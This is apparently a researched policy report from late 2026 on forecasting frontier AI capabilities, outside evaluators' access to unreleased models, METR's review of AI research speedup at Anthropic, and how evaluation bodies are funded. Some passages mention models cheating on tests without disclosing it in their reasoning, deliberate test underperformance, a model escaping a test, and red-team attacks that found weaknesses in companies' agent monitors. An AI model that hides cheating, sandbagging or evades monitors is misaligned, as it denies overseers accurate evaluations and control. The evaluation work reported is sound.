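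Open-ended problems have no wrong answer choices to distract the model, but long extrapolations are still difficult. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) predicted how often the largest model in an open family would solve grade-school mathematics problems. With one attempt per problem, the predictions became reliable only when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. The error in the negative logarithm of the solve rate then settled at about 10%. For a model that solves 37% of the problems, that would mean a prediction of 33% or 41%.

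*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) describes a way to forecast performance on a task using models that score zero on it. The researchers give each model part of a worked solution, for example with half the words hidden, and measure how its score rises as they reveal more. A larger model needs less help to reach the same score. If the smallest model needs to see 60% of the solution to get half the problems right, and each tenfold increase in compute lowers that by 20 points, then a model with a thousand times the compute should get half of them right with no help.

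Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on the Delphi models and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that GPT-4 had nearly mastered in 2023. Without hints, Delphi models did no better than noise until about 10^22 FLOP. Using only models of up to 10^20 FLOP, the researchers predicted the 10^23 FLOP model's score of 25.9% to within 3 points. A standard scaling law predicted a score 13 points too low. Across several model families and harder tests, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

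This is the most promising result for a law against building dangerous models, because it deals with abilities that small models don't yet show. But the method has not been tried on frontier models. The largest Delphi model used a hundredth of the compute at which the EU's stricter rules begin. The main results also leave out families in which every model scored above zero, where a standard scaling law would presumably do better. And the testers need either solutions to the problems or a stronger model that can solve them. For a test of weapons development, this means they need detailed instructions for making the weapon.

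*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports even smaller errors, an average of 2 points on 66 tasks. It uses a neural network to predict a model's later scores from inputs that include the model's earlier scores. An inspector could therefore use such a method to decide whether to stop a training run already under way, but not whether to let one start.

### Predicting the results of reinforcement learning

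Much of this work describes models as they come out of pretraining. Research on predicting what reinforcement learning adds is newer, and its extrapolations are much shorter.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on the problem. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

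R₀ is the model's success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

In their largest experiment, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. The results closely followed the prediction. Three runs with the same method gave estimated ceilings within about 2 percentage points of each other.

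Predicting the effect of doubling the compute may be an easy test near the ceiling, though. For a model with R₀ of 20%, A of 60%, B of 1 and C_mid of 10,000 GPU-hours, the formula gives 53% at 50,000 GPU-hours and 56% at 100,000. A prediction of no further progress would therefore be off by only 3 points.

The ceiling also depends on technical details. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods look better than others at first but do worse with more compute, so a regulator could not assume that one company's curve applies to another company.

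Researchers and forecasters have mainly measured success on problems held out from the training data, but regulators care more about abilities that the developer did not train for. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether predictions extend to such abilities. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning.

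They also compared the S-shaped curve with one that keeps rising by the same amount each time compute doubles. The two fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the curve that keeps rising, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Nobody could have told from the early data which curve to use, and the choice would matter a great deal over a longer extrapolation.

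Effects on other subjects were even harder to predict. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, the models' scores moved in opposite directions on many unrelated tests. If this also happens with frontier models, Halden could correctly predict its model's mathematics score but be unable to predict how the same training would affect its ability in chemistry.

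Frontier companies also increase compute by much more than a factor of two. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3. That is more than three doublings, so a method that works for one doubling covers less than a third of them.

A full forecast would combine both stages of training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the connection between them in small models that learn chess. Models with more pretraining consistently did better after further training on worked examples, before any reinforcement learning. This suggests that pretraining results can help predict later ones, at least when the later training stays the same. However, frontier models learn a much wider range of tasks than chess puzzles.

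The table compares the main results. The errors are in different units and on different tests, so they don't rank the methods.

| Source | Prediction | Increase in compute beyond the fit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Meta Models* | Loss of the largest Delphi model | 333 times | Off by 0.032 |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Benchmark scores | Up to 6.7 times | Average error below 3 points |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | GSM8K score of the largest Delphi model | 1,000 times | Within 3 points |
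| Khatri and colleagues | Success on problems like those in training | 2 times | Close match |
| Cheng and colleagues | Scores in several subjects | Nearly 2 times | Reliable in mathematics, unreliable in coding and planning |

### Predicting success from what a task demands

A regulator cannot tell from a model's score on one benchmark whether the model can do a different task. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to predict this by describing tasks and models in the same terms.

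The method uses 18 rubrics, each of which rates one kind of demand a task makes on a scale from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the task is and how much work it contains. A puzzle about what someone falsely believes may rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applies the rubrics, so the method can handle thousands of questions.

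The researchers then ran 15 language models on 16,108 rated questions from 20 benchmarks. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. METR's time horizon is defined similarly, as the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The 18 abilities make up the model's profile. For example, if there were only four abilities, a model with levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task demands level 4 of the second ability and the model has only level 2.

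For each model, Zhou and colleagues train a small statistical program to predict how likely the model is to succeed at a task. The program learns from the ratings and past results, and accounts for how easily someone could guess the answer. They measure its accuracy as the chance that it gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so random predictions would score 50%. The program scored 84% on tasks of a kind it had seen, 81% on new tasks and 75% on new benchmarks.

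An accuracy of 75% is useful for choosing a model for a job but weak for a legal decision about a single dangerous task. The drop on new benchmarks was also larger for reasoning models, the models a cap would mostly concern. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the drop to gaps in their data, since 20 benchmarks don't cover every combination of demands. If they are right, a wider collection of tasks would help.

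Unlike Epoch AI's index, which gives a single number, the profile would show that a specialized model was strong in science and weak elsewhere. A model's profile also stays the same when researchers add results from other models, whereas its index score can change. The scales have no upper limit in principle, but the collection had few tasks at level 5, and the best of the 15 models still solved many of them. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so a regulator would need much harder tasks to place today's models on the scales.

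The method can predict how an existing model will do on a new task, but someone first has to run the model on the rated questions. To use it before training, Halden would have to forecast the model's profile. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while training models to reason at length improves logical and quantitative reasoning. A forecaster would therefore probably need separate curves for different parts of the profile.

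The work comes mainly from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge and the Valencian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where José Hernández-Orallo leads much of it. Microsoft Research Asia and the Educational Testing Service, an American exam developer, also took part. Others have begun to use the scales. *Scales++* (2025) applies 16 of them to choose a small set of questions that can stand in for a whole benchmark.

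Many of the same researchers have a broader programme called Predictable AI. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) defines predictability as how far people can anticipate the important results of AI systems, such as performance and safety, and argues that developers should prioritise it over performance. It compares six self-driving cars that each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One fails only on winding roads, so its owner knows when not to use it. Another fails with no obvious pattern, which makes it much less useful. The programme also includes forecasts of what AI will be able to do in future years, but the paper deals mostly with individual systems and tasks.

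### Forecasting the frontier

Frontier forecasters try to predict how capable the best model will be on a certain date, whoever builds it. They often work from past trends and their own judgment, without knowing what any company plans to train.

The Forecasting Research Institute studies how well people predict AI capability. In 2022 it ran a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Through its current panel, LEAP, it asks similar groups and members of the public about AI.

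In October, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, included his own predictions.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (coding) score by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
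| METR's 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were more optimistic than most of the panel's but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic growth.

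Todd gives two main reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. On a logistic curve like Epoch AI's, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just doubled a very low score may soon make much larger gains.

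Most of these misses have one cause, so they are weaker evidence about forecasters than the same number of independent misses would be. Anyone who expected the faster trend to end would have forecast too low on mathematics, coding and revenue all at once. If progress slows next year, the same people could look too optimistic on every question.

Forecasts that covered only 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, against an actual score of 40.7%. The median was also about right on a test of AI research tasks, but it was 20 points too low on the hacking test Cybench and about 13 points too low on a test of computer use. The FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's for the end of 2026, so the choice of forecaster can matter as much as the time horizon.

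The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts and detailed scenarios. Its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, describes an unusually fast route to superintelligence, and many readers thought it extreme. According to Todd, events have since moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he examined. It underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The scenario's accuracy so far is only weak evidence for its later part, where AI speeds up its own development.

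In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model's time horizon on METR's tasks would rise from about five hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. She put a 60% chance on the range from about 15 to 40 hours. After METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, she wrote in March that 24 hours was no longer very plausible and raised her guess to over 100 hours.

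METR's November results are closer to the January forecast. At the current rate of doubling, the top figure of 27 hours would rise to about 35 by the end of December. METR has changed its tasks since then, so the comparison is not exact, but Cotra may have revised her forecast too far in response to one noisy measurement. A pacing authority that tightened its rules after every surprising result could overreact in the same way.

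Cotra also doubts that very long time horizons will mean much. People usually divide a project of several months into smaller pieces, so a team of agents that can each do two weeks of work might make progress on a project of any length. She doesn't expect this to work fully, because dividing a large project well is itself difficult. But if it works even fairly well, whether the forecast is 100 hours or 300 hours would be a poor guide to what such teams could do.

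AI systems now make forecasts too. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but by a margin so small that chance could easily explain it. In 2025 the professionals were clearly ahead. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring superforecasters for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so a regulator could get far more forecasts from AI for the same money.

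Most of that success is on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Alexander's list of open problems includes conditional forecasts, which predict what will follow if something else happens. A licensing office would need this kind of forecast, since it would ask how capable a model will be if Halden trains it as planned. It should also not rely on a forecast from an AI system made by the applicant.

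### The forecast a licence would need

A licence to train a model under a capability cap would depend on the second kind of forecast above, which predicts the planned model's test scores. The tests would have to cover the dangers the law is meant to prevent, and the forecast would have to be for the model after reinforcement learning, with the tools and computing budget that users will give it. A loss forecast would not be enough because it covers too little of the training. Officials can use a frontier forecast to predict when to expect applications near the limit, but not whether Halden's model will be ahead of the trend or behind it.

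Even good score forecasts would often leave it unclear whether a model will exceed a limit. If the median error is 4.3 points, as in van Adrichem and colleagues' tests, and forecasts are equally likely to be too high or too low, a model forecast to score 4.3 points below the limit has about a one in four chance of exceeding it. Nobody has published enough forecasts and results to calculate such a margin for frontier models after reinforcement learning.

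Officials could rely on shorter forecasts by approving training in stages. They would first compare Halden's loss forecast with the actual loss during pretraining, and stop the run if the model did much better than expected. They would then test the finished base model and approve only a doubling of reinforcement learning compute before the next test. A tenfold increase would take four steps. Each decision would rest on a shorter extrapolation, closer to what researchers have tested. However, Halden would already have a powerful model by the time officials refused the next step, so this kind of licence would need strict rules about who can use and copy an unfinished model.

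## What access evaluators have to frontier models

Officials could approve Halden's training in stages only if Halden let them test an unfinished model. AI companies have seldom let outsiders do that. Most independent measurements cover models that anyone can use, and outside the European Union, evaluators generally need the company's permission to get more access than that.

The table lists seven kinds of access, starting with the one that costs a company least.

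| Access | What an evaluator can establish | Recent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How released models compare and how fast they improve | Epoch AI, September 2026; METR, November 2026 |
| Early access before release | Whether a model has a dangerous ability before customers get it | US and UK institutes, since 2024; METR, September 2026 |
| Version without safeguards | What the model can do for someone who gets past its filters | UK institute, November 2026 |
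| The model's reasoning | Whether it cheated or noticed the test | METR, June 2026 |
| Further training | Whether it has abilities that ordinary tests miss | UK institute, for some models; anyone, for open-weight models |
| Unreleased internal models | How far the company is ahead of its own products | METR at four companies, early 2026 |
| Company records and staff | How the company uses its models and how fast it is progressing | METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026; EU AI Office, by formal request |

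An organization can have one kind of access without having all the kinds above it. METR, for instance, has seen benchmark scores for Anthropic models that it could not freely test.

### What each kind of access adds

Epoch AI's September index ranked models that customers could already use, so anyone with enough money can repeat the tests. Kinniment and colleagues also used only public models for METR's November update, including its 27-hour time horizon.

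Filters can make a public model look weaker than it is. Suppose Halden's product refuses to answer 90 of 100 questions about dangerous viruses and gets 8 of the other 10 right. It scores 8%, but if the refused questions are no harder than the rest, the model could answer about 80% of them. Someone who gets around the filters could use that stronger model. This is why the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) switched off the safeguards for its hardest hacking test.

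Early access lets evaluators find a dangerous ability before customers can use it, but they often have little time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in November. Anthropic gave METR 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and METR (2026) used five tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. Testing a model can help predict a future speedup, but only information from inside the company can show that one has already happened.

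Developers usually show customers at most a summary of a model's reasoning, but METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning when it looked for cheating. Evaluators can't rely on raw reasoning alone, since AISI found that models often don't mention their cheating in what they write.

The best way to check whether a developer has taught its model to fail tests is to train the model further. Suppose Halden's model scores 20% on a chemistry test, and 75% after an evaluator trains it on 50 worked solutions to other problems. It is unlikely to have learned that much chemistry from 50 examples, so it probably had the ability already. AISI says it often cannot train the models it tests. As a compromise, OpenAI did the extra training itself for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025, and METR reviewed the method and made recommendations, according to METR's *Updates* page. A reviewer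 in this role can find mistakes in the method but has to trust the company to report the results honestly.

None of this covers models that only a company's own staff use. In January 2025, METR argued that testing before release was not an adequate way to manage risk, because a model can be dangerous before the public gets it. It can escape from a test, someone can steal it, or the company can use it to build a stronger one. In its progress report that November, METR (2025) said it planned to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time.

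The first result was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning, and gave it non-public evidence about how well they controlled their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. The company could then decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but it had no editorial control over the public report.

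Evaluators inside a company can also test things that no benchmark measures. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported that it and the nonprofit Redwood Research had also found new weaknesses during a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. Companies also tell METR privately about some incidents, which the June progress report (METR, 2026) included in its analysis of agents' misbehaviour.

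### What METR found by reading the private risk reports

Anthropic publishes redacted reports on the risks of its models, and METR has reviewed fuller versions of several of them. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work and found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly (METR, 2026).

Anthropic argued in a February report that its models posed little catastrophic risk by automating AI research. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this, and also reviewed Anthropic's planned changes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what METR had seen beyond the public report: five redacted passages, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An employee could look up much more, but this was enough for METR to find a weak argument.

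The August report shows more clearly what the public can miss. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the two conditions for a model to cross it. Capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI that automates research, rather than more compute or other resources.

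In its public report, Anthropic called the speedup from AI significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

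The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate, but it would probably have led a reader to think Anthropic was further from its threshold than Anthropic believed. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

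### The study of AI research at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices and could use internal tools. Anthropic kept the power to require redactions.

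Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR studied AI's effect on research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about half a year of one person's work in total. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that it also saw measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute by field, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

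*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. For much of the study, METR relied on figures that Anthropic had produced.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

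The result depends on METR's method. Other reasonable choices gave factors from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. After also considering the non-public evidence, METR settled on a factor of about two for well-specified tasks, and said it would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3.

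Access to the scores of internal models made some difference. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress was steady except for one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview. The internal models make that hard to argue. They also helped raise the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document, though that change is small compared with the statistical interval.

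METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, the simplest reading is that AI added 0.8 and everything else added 0.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025. One possible factor, suggested by nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic got a large gain from reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

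Ryan Greenblatt, who works at METR, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. METR's conclusion is somewhat more credible because its staff were not looking for a high number, and especially because METR changed its mind after seeing evidence that was not public. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, since they cannot check that evidence themselves.

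Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of how quickly algorithms are improving, and details of the forecasts. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This finding may matter more for policy than the factor of two, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. The published report also gives no separate figures for each stage of training, so outsiders can't tell whether AI speeds up pretraining, reinforcement learning or both.

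METR also did not verify how Anthropic divides its compute between capability research and safety. The study was supposed to check this, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. A regulator enforcing a limit like Larsen and Dean's would need a check that the company could not cancel.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted study, interprets it as showing that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. Anthropic said in the registration document for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Both views are consistent with the estimate of 1.9, which has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The answer therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof, and Anthropic both wrote the rule and applies it.

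### Agreements, the accord and the EU's powers

METR needs developers' consent to test their models, and governments mostly do too. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. AISI also tests mainly by agreement. These arrangements can work well while both sides want them, but a company can give evaluators less time or a more limited version of a model, and a bad result doesn't oblige it to delay a release. The US center could test DeepSeek's models without an agreement because anyone can download them.

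Terms can also differ between projects. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its Opus 5.5 tests, though METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text. For the Frontier Risk Report, companies could withhold evidence but not change METR's wording. For the November study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. This right to disclose is valuable because it lets readers know which conclusions they can't check.

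The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, makes outside evaluation more common. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before those standards exist. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), and the accord follows that approach.

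According to Anthropic, companies pledge in the accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge alone leaves it largely unclear how much access they will have, which could range from reading a company's safety policy to searching its internal records. Anthropic's own evaluators include METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

In the EU, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model without the company's permission. Article 92 of the AI Act allows this if the information the office has requested is not enough to judge whether the company complies, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk. The office can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can ask for access through an API, the connection that programs use to send requests to a model, or through other technical means, including source code. As written,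 the article covers most of the kinds of access in the table.

The Office has barely used these powers, and by early December it had publicly confirmed only requests for information. Useful inspection of a model also requires expertise, and the Office relies partly on METR, which says it gives the Office technical assistance.

The more basic dispute is whether the powers cover a model that a company uses only internally. Lawyers who think the powers do not cover such models can cite the Act's exemption for models used in research before they reach the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that a company's duties should not apply to a model it uses for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights.

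The same recital also supports the other side, since it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties because of how much harm they could do. The Commission's guidelines, which cover a model from the start of pretraining, support that side too. An agent that breaks into another organization's computers may also affect people's rights, even if its developer intended it only for a test.

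The Commission's case seems strongest for a model that a company is preparing to sell, since early checks on a future product serve the law's purpose. It is weaker for a model that Halden never intends to release. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty that its articles lack. Until the EU's Court of Justice decides, the AI Office may have less power over the models that speed up a company's research than over the chatbot it sells. METR has examined that research at Anthropic, but only at Anthropic's invitation.

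### Why companies restrict access

Anthropic gives two main reasons for keeping information from the public. Some of it could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of compute and training. Supporters of pacing should take seriously Anthropic's worry that disclosure could speed up other developers, because a report warning about acceleration could cause it by revealing a better training method.

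Security is also a fair concern, because every outsider with access is another target for attackers. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. It also limits what its own staff know, using six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

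Giving evaluators access also takes up employees' time. METR thanked staff at the four companies in its Frontier Risk Report for substantial effort on a process that had no template. Fifteen interviews take little time for a company of Anthropic's size, but preparing data and checking drafts for secrets probably take much longer. This work should take less time if evaluators ask every company for the same records in the same format.

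According to PulseAugur's summary of a 2025 post, METR acknowledged that disclosure could leak competitive information or give developers a reason not to look for risks. It suggested that companies could share the most sensitive material only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the full November study from Anthropic, which would let legislators examine the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

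Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that when evaluators base their conclusions on evidence others can't see, the field can't debate their methods and develop standards, even if the evaluators are trustworthy. An auditor usually checks a specific claim against a settled standard, but the science of whether people could lose control of AI has no settled methods, and companies don't make standardized claims for an auditor to verify.

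Access also doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter too, EconoTimes reports. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Anthropic says evaluators should have expertise and be independent, without shares in the company. METR disclosed that one member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

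Even an evaluator that refuses a company's money can depend on the company for access. METR noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect what companies let it see in the future. Companies could reduce this problem by giving a second team the same confidential evidence and asking it to write its conclusions separately. Readers still could not see the evidence, but they would learn whether the two teams reached the same conclusion.

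## Who pays for capability measurement

A second team reviewing the same confidential evidence would need its own funding, ideally not from the company it was judging. Few organizations have money for such work. METR and Epoch AI rely mainly on donations, while governments pay for the security institutes and the EU AI Office.

### Budgets and staff

| Organization | Latest figures | Main payers | Staff |
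|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $13.6 million income, $8.2 million spending (2024) | Donors | 25 technical and 7 operations staff, plus leaders and policy staff (2026) |
| Epoch AI | $26.7 million in listed grants (January to October 2026) | Coefficient Giving | 13 (2022) |
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million (2026/27) | UK government | Over 100 technical staff |
| US center (CAISI) | $11 million (fiscal 2026) | US government | – |
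| EU AI Office | €9.1 million for outside contracts, own budget – | EU budget | 140, about 40 of them on AI safety (2026) |

A dash means the published accounts or budget papers behind the table give no figure. The amounts cover everything each organization does, including work unrelated to measuring capability, so they are only a rough guide.

Donations made up 99.7% of METR's income in 2024, and salaries took about half of its spending, according to tax data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. No listed key employee earned more than about $275,000, even counting pay from related organizations. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, wrote that fundraising limits how many people METR can hire, especially because AI companies' pay has risen so fast. In late 2025 METR said that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026.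 The total, about $15 million, is almost twice what it spent in 2024.

Epoch AI's tax return is a poor guide to its size. Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc* gives an income of $180,010 for 2024, but a single grant that April was worth $4.1 million. Another nonprofit probably received the grant on Epoch's behalf, as Rethink Priorities did when Epoch started in 2022. The grant list in Epoch AI's *Our funding* is more useful, but it omits how many years each grant covers. The largest, $22.7 million in October 2026, could therefore be one year's budget or several.

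The UK institute has the most secure public funding. The British science ministry, DSIT (2025), gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, which it considers enough to maintain current operations. Inflation will reduce what that buys, and the institute's tests are getting harder to build. The same plan gives £131 million in 2026/27 to the National Measurement System, which maintains the country's physical measurement standards.

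The US center has roughly a seventh of the UK institute's budget. The 2026 spending agreement, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, reserved at least $55 million for NIST's AI research but only "up to" $10 million of it for the center. In January, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the center could benefit from more resources, FedScoop (2026) reported. The administration then requested $28 million for the center for fiscal 2027, according to Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*. It also asked Congress to cut funding for NIST's laboratories from $844 million to $729 million. A draft House bill would authorize $100 million a year for the center for three years, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body*. Congress would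 still have to appropriate the money.

The EU AI Office buys much of its technical help. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender in six parts, five of them on particular risks. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* lists €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, €2 million for hacking, €1.8 million for loss of control and €1.2 million for manipulation. According to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI leads the group that won the weapons contract. Over three years, the group must model the risks, build tests and assess frontier models. FAR.AI has two partners and three subcontractors, so if the EU pays the full €1.8 million, the six organizations will share an average of €600,000 a year.

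SecureBio (2026), one of the partners, also has a contract with the US center to develop biological tests and is one of Anthropic's outside evaluators. Governments and companies are hiring from the same small pool of specialists. Sharing them is efficient, but a regulator who wants a second opinion may find that the second evaluator has already worked on the first one's test.

The table omits university groups because their costs are spread across salaries, research grants and donated computing. The Forecasting Research Institute studies many subjects besides AI, so its total budget would be a poor measure of its spending on capability forecasts. Single projects give a better idea of the cost. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the 400,000 GPU-hours used in Khatri and colleagues' study would cost $800,000, which few university departments could afford for one paper.

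### METR's donations and free tokens

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its first large grant came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED, and its other supporters include the Pew and Packard foundations and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR also lists the UK institute as a funder and earns a small part of its income by advising the EU AI Office on how to assess loss of control.

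METR's rule on individual donors has become stricter. Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from AI company employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such donations made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier AI company makes or directs. The new rule costs METR some money, since these employees are among the people most likely to be both rich and worried about AI. But METR no longer has to decide who counts as a senior decision-maker.

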